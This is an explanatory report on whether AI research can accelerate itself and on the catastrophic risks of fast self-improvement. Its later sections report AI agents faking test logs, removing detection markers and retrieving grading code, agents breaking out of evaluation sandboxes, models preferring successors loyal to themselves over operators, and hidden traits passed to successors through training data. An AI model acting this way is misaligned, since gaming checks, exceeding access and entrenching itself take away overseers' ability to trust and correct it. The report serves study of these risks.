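A product below 1 can still speed up progress a lot. Suppose it is 0.5 and the company keeps adding chips and staff at its usual rate. The first round of feedback adds half of the original progress, the next adds a quarter, then an eighth, and the pace settles at twice what it would be without feedback. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast is therefore consistent with a product well below 1.

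### Estimating the three numbers

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the returns to research by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of effort. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have AI companies' staff and chips, so the returns are about 1. They take capability to rise by 6.5 points on the Epoch index each time efficiency grows by a factor of e. To meet the condition, research effort then has to rise by 1/6.5, or about 15%, per index point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

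Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold benefit. Quadrupling over 16 points gives an observed growth rate of about 9% per point. The product is then 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6, so progress would slow if Anthropic stopped adding chips and staff.

As an average, 9% is probably too high. It assumes that a fourfold gain for staff is a fourfold gain in research effort, but effort also includes experimental compute. If labour and compute count equally, quadrupling labour only doubles effort, and the figure falls to about 4%. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate.

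But the average would not show a recent change. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold benefit in March 2026 and a twelvefold one in October. At 15% per index point, the benefit triples in about seven points. If Anthropic's models gained fewer than seven points between March and October, the recent response was above the threshold, at least according to these unreliable surveys. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to keep rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

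The result depends just as much on the returns to research. The table keeps their other numbers and changes only how fast algorithmic efficiency grows.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research | Rise in effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models of fixed size) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 3-fold (their choice) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess for the whole of training) | 2.1 | 7% |

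The observed 9% is enough only in the last row. If most past gains were scale-dependent improvements, the first row may be the best guide to a company that has stopped adding chips.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate the response of effort without surveys. If a company divides its budget sensibly, the response equals the share of research spending that goes on inference, multiplied by γ, the fractional increase in copies of a model that is worth as much as one more index point. Older estimates put γ between 0.15 and 0.3. A company that spends a tenth of its research budget on inference would then have a response of only 1.5% to 3% per point, and a product of 0.1 to 0.2. To reach a response of 15%, it would have to spend half of the budget on inference if γ is 0.3, and all of it if γ is 0.15. Even a company without human researchers could not spend its whole budget on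 inference, because it would still have to pay for experiments.

No company has published this share, though the hundredfold rise in coding inference at OpenAI suggests that it is growing quickly.

A product above 1 might not last either. If AI can improve only some stages of training, the acceleration stops once those stages take almost no compute. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts".

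### Simulating a fully automated company

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, starts from the day AI takes over all research at an AI company. Thirty AIs replace each human researcher. Each is as capable as the person it replaces and thinks 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much labour. Its stock of chips stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work for safety or legal checks.

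The simulation tracks "software", meaning everything that improves AI apart from compute. Software doubles when an improvement is as useful for research as running twice as many copies. Davidson and Houlden assume that software had recently doubled every three months and accounted for half of AI progress. Automation first speeds this up by a factor of between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. After that, each doubling takes

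2^(p × (1/r − 1))

times as long as the last. Here p measures how much extra parallel labour speeds up research, and r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research labour. The process accelerates if r is above 1. This r already includes the feedback from better software to more research, so it corresponds to Cunningham and colleagues' whole product and not just to their returns to research.

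With the median speed-up of 8, the first doubling takes about 11 days. The table shows the first year with p at its median of 0.3 and no limit on software.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Doublings in the first year | Equivalent years of earlier AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.053 | 19 | 2.4 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 32 | 4 |
| 1.2 | 0.966 | infinitely many, after 11 months | no limit |

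Even when each doubling takes longer than the last, the first year brings more than two years' worth of progress because of the initial jump.

Infinite progress in 11 months is impossible, so Davidson and Houlden put a ceiling on training efficiency. They assume that training could become between a million and 10¹⁶ times as efficient before reaching it. They start from the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up, perhaps 10²⁴ operations, and compare it with the 10²⁸ they assume for training the first fully automated researcher. They then guess how far human learning is from the best possible, since people see little data and spend much of their time on matters unrelated to AI. They call this part of the model a massive uncertainty.

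r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after one-sixth of the doublings. With the median ceiling, training efficiency has improved about 70-fold by then, and progress is at most about a third faster than on the first day. So in the middle of the assumed range, most of the speed comes from the initial jump rather than from acceleration.

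Davidson and Houlden derive their starting value of r, 1.2, from Epoch AI's estimate that the training efficiency of image-recognition models doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. They double this to 2.8 because more efficient training also gives smarter models, and raise it to 4 for improvements such as scaffolds. They then reduce it to 3 because experimental compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer move to larger scales, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen over time. Without the first adjustment, the result would be about 0.6. They use a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first.

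After running the simulation with many random combinations of these values, they put about a 60% probability on at least three years of AI progress happening within one year, and about 20% on at least ten. Three years of progress is about a thousandfold increase in effective compute. Fitting thirty years of progress into one would require a much higher ceiling or a completely different way of building AI.

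These speeds are relative to the pace of 2020 to 2024. If METR is right about Anthropic, part of the initial jump has already happened, and full automation would add less. Davidson and Houlden anticipated this in a second version, in which AI speeds up research gradually over five years. The chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changed, but the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to about 30%, because this version starts further from the ceiling and with higher returns.

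### When experiments become the bottleneck

A company that automates research gets far more labour but no more chips on which to test ideas. How much this matters depends on whether labour can take the place of compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution (σ). If researchers can make up for missing compute by designing cleverer experiments, σ is high. If every idea needs a test of a fixed size, σ is zero. The standard formula, with labour (L) and compute (C) weighted equally, is

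research effort = (½ × L^s + ½ × C^s)^(1/s), where s = 1 − 1/σ

and at σ = 1 it becomes √(L × C). With compute fixed at 1, it gives these results:

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 900 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | just under 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 30 | unlimited |
| 2 | 4.3 | 240 | unlimited |

If σ is 0.5, automation can at most double research effort, and self-improvement soon dies out. Davidson and Houlden assume σ is 1. The three cases still give fairly similar results at ten times the labour, which is Cotra's rough estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers today, so present experience is a poor guide to what would happen at 900 times the labour.

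Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to estimate the elasticity in 2025. They used data on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. The companies responded by buying far more compute per researcher, which suggests that the two are good substitutes, with an elasticity of about 2.6. But the largest models also grew, so experiments at close to full size became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of such experiments a company could afford, they estimated an elasticity of about zero.

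They lean towards the second result, but much of their data was guesswork. For example, they assumed that every company divided its compute between research and training as OpenAI did in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

Redirecting compute from training to experiments would not help much. Experiments already used about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so cancelling every final training run would have increased the compute for experiments by only about 11%.

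Which elasticity applies depends on how well small models predict large ones. If they predict well, better researchers can choose more informative tests. If an improvement shows up only at full size, extra researchers mostly wait for chips. Forethought points out that companies have never been able to run many full-size experiments, because their largest models grew along with their supply of chips, and that progress continued anyway. This is a good argument against an elasticity near zero, although the small experiments also grew over that time.

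In reality, the supply of chips can also grow. More capable models earn more revenue, which pays for more compute, and Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in an extended version of their condition. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could also speed up progress by improving chip design and production, even if the software loop is too weak on its own. These loops take longer than the software loop because the chips have to be built.

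### A million researchers at once

Thirty researchers working side by side achieve less than one researcher working thirty times as fast, because they duplicate work and wait for each other's results. Davidson and Houlden assume that multiplying the number of researchers by n multiplies their useful labour by n^0.6, so 30 copies of an AI researcher do the work of about 8. After also allowing for fixed compute, they find that 30 times as many researchers make software progress 2.8 times as fast, while a 30-fold increase in thinking speed makes it 5.5 times as fast. On the same assumptions, a million copies thinking at human speed would make progress about 63 times as fast.

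Even that may be too optimistic. Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents solve many problems faster but help much less on harder ones. The gains he found in experiments were far smaller than those assumed in models of an intelligence explosion. One reason may be that copies of the same model tend to produce the same ideas, as Salvaggio also argued.

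Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment from July 2026 in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that many programmers compete to train faster. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. People kept finding more, at an estimated labour cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' results come from a single run, and results with a different model or scaffold might level off later.

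Large groups of agents can sometimes solve very hard problems. Many people credit such a group with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians can check a step in a proof with little compute, so thousands of agents can work on different steps at the same time. In AI research, however, each agent might need chips to run its next experiment.

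### The time it takes to train a successor

A better training recipe doesn't improve the AI researchers until somebody uses it to train a new model. If training takes three months, the improved researchers arrive three months after the discovery, however fast the current ones work.

A company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training instead of making the model more capable. Forethought tested this by requiring training time to halve whenever the speed of software progress doubled. In a typical accelerating case, the speed of progress then doubles after six doublings of software instead of five. The probability of making three years' progress in one year was almost unchanged, so retraining slows the acceleration but doesn't prevent it, as long as training can keep getting shorter.

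In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) borrows the reproduction number from epidemiology, where it is the number of people each patient infects. For AI, it is the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. As in Cunningham and colleagues' condition, which he reached independently, small gains grow if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below.

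With a fixed delay between an improvement and its effect on research, a gain can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each cycle. If the number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, a small lead grows at most 2.25-fold in a year. Adding researchers or compute brings the company closer to this maximum but not past it. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* reaches a related conclusion, that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the cycle time rapidly approaches zero. The 11-month explosion in the table above depends on the cycle time shrinking in this way.

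Burtsev also shows that an industry can pass the threshold even if no single company does. Suppose each of two laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.7 on its own. If each also gains 0.4 from the other's published methods, tools and departing staff, the pair's number is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. Measurements inside one company, such as METR's at Anthropic, would miss this.

### The case that the loop is too weak

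Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, concludes that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He uses Cunningham and colleagues' model but gets a much lower result than their 0.6. His range matches what their budget method gives if a tenth of research spending goes to inference. The two results therefore differ mostly because of a disagreement about how much extra research a better model produces, which no company has publicly measured.

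Naam's most striking evidence comes from OpenAI, which used 124 times as many tokens (pieces of text that a model reads or writes) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. This shows that most of the extra AI activity didn't lead to extra experiments. It is weaker evidence that the activity did little to help research, because the number of experiments also depends on the supply of chips, and AI may have helped researchers choose better experiments or avoid bugs. If each experiment became twice as informative, running 1.6 times as many would amount to more than three times the research.

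The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects friction to gradually slow the self-improvement loop. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), he argues that agents are good at improving a single score, such as a model's error on test text, while the best researchers balance many goals at once. He estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially doing so without making the model worse at something else. He remembers similar hopes for automated neural network design between 2017 and 2022, but it never changed his job.

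Lambert also thinks people will remain a bottleneck. A researcher can usefully direct three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 tasks for them every day, and he expects the models to run into the same difficulty. Companies are also unlikely to hand over billions of dollars' worth of compute to agents without people deciding what to bet on. So he expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

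His point about single scores is consistent with what happened when agents attempted whole research papers. But METR has since found that Anthropic's progress sped up, at least on well-specified tasks, so friction had not prevented acceleration by October 2026. His prediction of linear progress is also hard to test, because whether progress looks linear depends on the scale used to measure it. A steady rise on the Epoch index, for example, already requires effective compute to grow exponentially.

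*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), a post of 12 November, divides the loop into three stages. In the first, more capable models add research labour, and Davidson now thinks this stage is much stronger than he had believed. In the second, labour adds to total research effort. He thinks this stage is stronger too, because progress has doubled without running into a shortage of compute, but he still finds it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later. In the third, research effort produces more capable models, and he raised his estimate of this stage's strength only slightly.

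He considers the report strong evidence that full automation is close but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion, which he says is still uncertain. Even if AI progress doesn't keep accelerating, he expects full automation to make it two to three times as fast.

The argument about the second stage holds up against the strictest view of bottlenecks. By Cotra's method, algorithmic efficiency must grow almost three times as fast for overall progress to double, but with an elasticity of 0.5, research effort could at most double. However, Davidson assumes that only labour grew faster than before. If Anthropic also increased its experimental compute, as Tadepalli argues, the acceleration is weaker evidence that labour can replace compute.

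### Forecasts and what they assume

Some forecasts are about when AI will be able to do all AI research, and others are about how fast progress will be after that. The first kind can come true even if the product of the three numbers stays below 1.

In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that an AI could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. AI would have to learn research judgment as well as coding to do this, but the forecast could come true without each successor arriving more quickly than the last.

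The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, expects full automation earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than replace its AIs with the best human team in the world. Before METR's report, the most confident of them had put the chance of such an AI arriving before 2029 at 50%.

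This forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. It also relies on METR's subjective judgment that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. Naam objects that such forecasts use benchmark scores, which greatly overstate what AI does in practice inside OpenAI and Google.

In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median probability was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Davidson and Houlden's 60% estimate from the same month is not directly comparable, because they assume that full automation has already happened.

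The shortest forecast came from Cotra, who said on 6 November 2026 that naively extrapolating the recent acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. This assumes that the acceleration compounds, with each improvement speeding up researchers by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The product must be above 1 already or very soon, and a chip shortage must not interrupt the acceleration. The public evidence is consistent with this, but also with a product of 0.5 and the same doubling of progress so far.

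Others have shortened their forecasts since METR's report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's prediction of very rapid progress very soon. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, a podcast episode from 24 November, expects superintelligence by 2030. This forecast leaves several years for new chip factories and power stations, so it depends less than Cotra's extrapolation on what AI can achieve with the chips companies already have. It depends more on whether companies can keep building, and local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

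## Why fast self-improvement is considered a catastrophic risk

People who expect AI progress to accelerate sharply often regard the acceleration itself as a danger. Their argument has four premises.

1. Capabilities can rise faster than safeguards, tests and institutions adapt.
2. Flaws in an AI system's aims can pass to the successors it helps to build, and may grow.
3. A lead gained in this way can give one company, state or AI system power that others cannot check.
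4. Errors at that level of capability may be irreversible.

The argument does not require a conscious or hostile machine, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* stresses. It also does not require an intelligence explosion, because progress only has to outpace the safeguards. The evidence for the premises is uneven because researchers can test whether one model passes its flaws to another but cannot run an experiment on a permanent loss of control.

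### Safeguards that arrive too late

Suppose a company used to produce a new model every year and now makes the same progress in two months. It finishes one model on 1 January and begins a three-month safety evaluation. The next model is ready on 1 March, a month before the evaluation ends, and the company is already using it to develop the one due on 1 May. At the old pace, the same evaluation would have ended nine months before the next model arrived.

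To keep the old margin, the company would have to finish the evaluation in about two weeks. More chips would speed up some of the tests, but observing an agent's behavior over several weeks of work would still take that long. If a legislature needs 18 months to pass a law, AI makes nine years' worth of progress before it passes. The company can't rely on old results either, because safety training that worked on one version of a model may not work on the next, as Zheng and colleagues point out.

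*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls the difference between what AI can do and what people can control the "capability–control gap". Neither capability nor control has an agreed unit of measurement, and a widening gap isn't dangerous if the safeguards started with a large margin, so the timeline alone doesn't establish the premise. But the margin looks small. In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026), who wants governments to slow AI development, points out that companies could not prevent numerous escapes from test environments in the summer of 2026. METR's estimate is that Anthropic was then progressing only about twice as fast as before.

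If AI research doubles in speed, a year's progress takes six months, and a three-month evaluation still ends in time for developers to act on the results. The pace may settle near that level if better AI doesn't speed up research enough to sustain the acceleration, and developers could then correct mistakes as they appear.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI doubt that gradual progress would be enough. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that science usually corrects its errors through repeated testing, which works when a mistaken belief does little harm before somebody refutes it. But an overly optimistic safety assessment can lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. Gradual progress therefore helps most with flaws that show up early and do limited damage. That probably covers most of the flaws found so far, but the argument for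 catastrophic risk concerns flaws that show up late or do severe damage.

### How a flaw could pass to a successor

Models write some of the training data for later models, and a flaw can pass through that data even when nobody can see it there. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) describes the method. A "teacher" model is instructed to love cats and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and use the rest to fine-tune a "student", which is the same model without the instruction. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than it did before the fine-tuning.

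According to Cloud and colleagues, the student picks up the teacher's preferences because both start from the same parameters. Training the student to imitate anything the teacher writes, even just numbers, moves its parameters towards the teacher's.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) passed on a tendency to cheat, which, unlike a liking for cats, is harmful. Their teacher played chess against a program that it could beat only by hacking the game, for example by overwriting the position on the board. The researchers altered the teacher's internal activity until it tried to hack every game. Students trained on 100,000 of its number sequences tried to hack 58.3% of their games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students trained on numbers from control teachers.

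A teacher model also passed on a hidden rule to its student. The teacher learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, and then wrote number sequences with no names or French in them. A developer who read all of this training data would have found nothing wrong. After training on it, the student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names.

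However, the students were less flawed than their teachers. In the chess experiment, the student picked up about 53% of the teacher's extra tendency to hack. If each generation picked up the same share from the last, and nothing else added to the flaw, only about 15% would be left after three generations.

The effect is also much weaker between different models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested how animal preferences pass from teacher to student in small models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed the preference more strongly than every control, and the median rise was 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting parameters and had seen their training text in a different order, 19% did, and the median rise was 0.8 points. A company that trains its next model from scratch therefore runs less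 risk from this channel than one that keeps fine-tuning the same model.

The effect also depends on small details of the training. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on instead of all the parameters, and found that the effect disappeared when they trained everything. The opening instructions mattered too: one student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the same instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% when given none. Tang and colleagues did get transfer while training all the parameters of a small model, so LoRA is not essential. Still, an effect this fragile may not survive the many stages of training a commercial model.

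### How a flaw could grow

A flaw can spread over generations if agents that have it are more likely to be selected. Suppose 1% of candidate agents fake their test results and always pass, while honest agents pass 10% of the time, and the developer makes the same number of copies of each agent that passes. The fakers' share rises to 9% after one round, 50% after two and 91% after three.

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that its coding agent, which rewrote its own scaffold, sometimes wrote a fake log showing that its code had passed tests it had never run. The log then became part of the agent's input, so the agent later proceeded as if the tests had passed.

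The researchers then asked the system to fix this fault. They placed hidden markers around the results of real tool use, and a checking program flagged a fake if those markers appeared in the agent's own writing. One version reduced the faking and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another removed the markers, against its instructions, and got a perfect score. The checker could no longer detect faking, so it ranked this version above the one that had made real progress. NIST, the American standards agency, uses the term "reward hacking" for cases where a system finds an unintended way to get a high reward.

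This shows that selection by score can favour tampering without anyone intending it. It is weaker evidence about successors with different aims, because the underlying model never changed. The researchers also caught the tampering easily, since the system kept a readable record of every edit to its code. Training a new model changes billions of unlabelled numbers and leaves no such record.

Far more capable agents interfered with their evaluations in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI also reported that some agents had changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. These incidents don't show that the agents were trying to influence a later model. But in automated AI research,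 the evaluator determines which changes go into the next model, so tampering with it would affect that model whatever the agents' motive.

Drift can also come from an agent's experience. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes agents that keep a record of which actions brought the most reward. If breaking a rule keeps bringing more reward than following it, the record gradually outweighs the agent's original training. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites evidence that continued training easily disrupts safe behaviour, which may therefore degrade faster than skills.

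Developers can watch for such drift. *SAHOO* (2026) measured how far a model's outputs moved from the original during self-improvement and treated certain safety constraints as fixed. Quality rose while alignment stayed stable on three types of task. This is encouraging, but such a check protects only the qualities it measures.

### When each generation vouches for the next

A flaw could also get through because the AI that checks the successor makes an honest mistake. Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps produce the evidence that the next one is safe. People check the first generation themselves, then rely on it to help check the second, and so on up to systems far more capable than any person. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this plan could fail even if no agent sabotages the work.

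One reason is that many pieces of evidence can share the same mistake. Suppose ten studies find no sign that the next model is deceptive, and each had a 30% chance of missing deception. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten would miss it is about six in a million. If they all rely on one assumption about how models behave, and that assumption has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten would miss it rises to at least about 5%. If every handover from one model to the next carries a separate 5% risk, the chance that at least one of ten goes wrong is about 40%.

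People share blind spots, but agents copied from one model probably share more. Agents also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. Training on human approval makes this problem worse because it removes the mistakes reviewers catch and leaves the ones they tend to miss.

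### Would an AI hesitate to build its successor?

An AI with its own aims would face the same problem as its developers. If it doesn't know how to give those aims to a more capable successor, building that successor could defeat them. Such an AI might refuse to help build one, or do the work badly, and self-improvement would then slow down just when it became dangerous.

*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) tested what models say they would do with a successor. Five models were fine-tuned on statements that expressed no wishes but described what the word "I" refers to, such as the model's goal, its preferences or its whole family of models. In one scenario, the model had developed a more capable successor and was about to retire. It could train the successor as its own continuation, make it obey the retired model over the operator, or have it follow the operator.

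The original models chose the operator 96% of the time. Models trained to identify with their goal, preferences or family chose the operator only 41–46% of the time, and otherwise mostly chose a continuation of themselves. Models trained to identify with their exact parameters or with the running program, neither of which a successor could share, still chose the operator about 85% of the time.

These questions were hypothetical, and their fixed answers didn't include declining to build the successor, so the results don't show whether an AI would hesitate. They do suggest that an AI might instead go ahead and try to shape the successor. An AI confident it could do this would have no reason to hesitate, and one that did hesitate might be replaced by a more willing model. Hesitation could therefore delay some dangerous cases, but it seems unwise to rely on it.

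### A lead that others cannot check

When progress speeds up, a lead of the same number of months represents more progress. Suppose two companies follow the same path and one is three months ahead. If both speed up sixfold, a three-month lead equals 18 months of progress at the old pace. If only the leader speeds up sixfold, after six months it is 33 months ahead, measured at the old pace. In practice the lead would probably be smaller, since methods and staff move between companies.

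The danger from such a lead depends on who controls the AI. If the AI does exactly what its operators want, a company's leaders or a government could use it to overpower rivals or their own citizens. People who seize power have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom can refuse. If AI did most of that work, far fewer people would have to cooperate.

In a loss of control, the AI acts on aims that nobody chose. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* draws on a 2022 argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that resources and continued operation are useful for many different goals. A capable system might therefore seek both even if it did not want power for its own sake, though the argument does not show that every capable system would. People could also lose control without any conflict, by handing over one decision after another until they could not realistically take them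 back.

Making AI more obedient reduces the risk of losing control of it but may make it easier for people to seize power, because an obedient AI serves whoever gives the orders. A few insiders might also train a secret loyalty into a model, so that it behaves normally except when it can quietly advance their interests. Dubiński and colleagues chose their experiments partly as stand-ins for this kind of hidden behaviour. The French rule suggests that a successor could inherit a secret loyalty through harmless-looking data, though they did not test this.

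A large lead in AI research may not bring power over anything else. Linch, who warns of the danger, notes that AI in mid-2026 could solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics but could not independently run a medium-sized internet business. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists several conditions for an AI to cause an existential catastrophe by itself, including capability, autonomy, access to outside systems, the ability to keep operating, and weak safeguards. Faster AI research directly increases only capability, and people decide much of the rest.

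This is a good reason to doubt that a company could go from a research breakthrough to dominating the world in a few weeks. It is less reassuring about the computer systems that much of the economy runs on, because an AI that is very good at programming is likely to be good at breaking into them too. A narrow lead could therefore bring power over networks well before it brought power over factories or armies.

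### Errors that nobody can undo

Even terrible disasters usually leave survivors who can rebuild. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore separates severe harm from three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a loss of human influence over the future. People live in many places and can adapt, so anyone arguing that AI could cause extinction has to explain why every attempt at survival would fail. Permanent loss of influence needs less explanation, because whoever holds the power, a person or an AI, can use it to prevent a reversal.

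Switching the AI off may not work either. People would first have to notice the problem, then stop copies running in many places, and by then they might depend on the AI for essential services. These obstacles are plausible, but no one has shown that a current system could overcome a determined effort to shut it down. The fourth premise is therefore based much more on reasoning about future systems than on experiments.

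Speed makes permanent errors more likely only if it weakens the checks on each new generation. Suppose each generation carries a 1% risk of an irreversible mistake, and ten generations separate today's systems from some level of capability. The total risk is just under 10%, whether the ten generations take ten years or 20 months. But if rushed checks double the risk per generation to 2%, the total rises to about 18%. The added risk from speed therefore depends largely on whether AI can also speed up the checks.

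### Automating safety research

AI can already do some safety research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes teams of five agents working on ten known faults, including deception, flattery and inventing facts. The agents read earlier papers, proposed training methods and tested them on small models in runs of about half an hour, continuing for up to 48 hours. For all ten faults, the top-ranked method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen.

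Twenty-eight safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each idea. For each fault, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after about six hours of searching on average. The comparison favours the agents because they could test and revise about 150 methods per fault, while the researchers could not revise theirs. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, so a company could afford a lot of this work.

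Another of their experiments is closer to recursive self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it raised the early version's score in a simulated behaviour audit to 65%. The released version, which had been through Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72%. A weaker model can therefore make a stronger one behave better, at least on faults that people have already identified and can measure.

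ReSI, the automated safety system from Zheng and colleagues, had more mixed results over several rounds. It made four models much harder to attack, but each stopped improving after one to three accepted rounds. ReSI used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as its research agent, and a stronger agent might have gone further. Its checks on instruction-following and refusals always used the original model as the baseline, so that small losses could not build up over the rounds. One model, Ministral, passed both checks, but its score on a difficult science test that neither check covered fell from 71% to 66%.

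Capability research has a similar weakness, but its results are usually easier to check, for example by having a program count how many coding tasks a model solves. No program can safely measure whether a powerful model would betray its developers if it had the chance, so researchers use substitutes such as honesty tests and simulated temptations. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the main difficulty is judging what these substitutes prove, and that people do this unreliably. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to this kind of research. They also warn that some faults may appear only after days of agent activity, in which case safety would improve more slowly than capability.

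Automated safety researchers can also cheat. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of the cheating agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, but some disguised forbidden plans to get them past the reviewing program. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating, but they note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

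How much automation could shorten the three-month evaluation depends on how much of the work software can do. If AI makes that part ten times faster, the evaluation fits into two months only if the part is at least 37% of the work. If the next generation arrives after one month, the part has to be at least 74% for the evaluation to finish in time. The rest still takes as long as people need to decide what the results mean.

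## When capability growth goes unmonitored

Capability growth is unmonitored when AI systems become able to do more and the people responsible for oversight do not observe it in time to act. A safety evaluation can start only when somebody knows there is a new capability to evaluate, and even an accurate measurement can come too late. METR (2026) recorded its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, on 23 September and published them 47 days later, on 9 November. It thought the model was substantially better than the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks that software can check, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. If METR had concluded that the model probably could, the public might have waited just as long to find out.

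### Who fails to see what

The public and most governments first see a model when a company releases it. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that developers often use new models to speed up their own research before releasing them. Some models are never released. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that it had an internal model more powerful than its best public one and did not plan to release it.

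General benchmarks would have shown little of Model 2's improvement. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that it was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, or about a month of progress. The gap was wider on CoBench, Anthropic's test of whether models can find the root cause of problems that its researchers had already solved. Model 2 diagnosed 62.8% of them, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. The gain was therefore largest in the ability that matters most for self-improvement, and outsiders know about it only because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

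Outside evaluators may see much more than the public does but be unable to share it. METR, for example, could not publish most of its best evidence from Anthropic.

A developer can also lose track of how capable its own models are, for example when its tests become too easy. If a new model improves enough to raise a score from 50% to 73% on a test of 100 tasks, the gain is easy to see. If the old model already scored 97%, the same improvement raises the score only to about 99%, and chance alone can move a score that high by a point or two. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found Anthropic's benchmarks increasingly saturated in this way.

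Even good tests don't help if nobody looks at what happens during them. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during evaluations, and that the company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records. Outside testers have also found gaps in how developers monitor their own AI agents.

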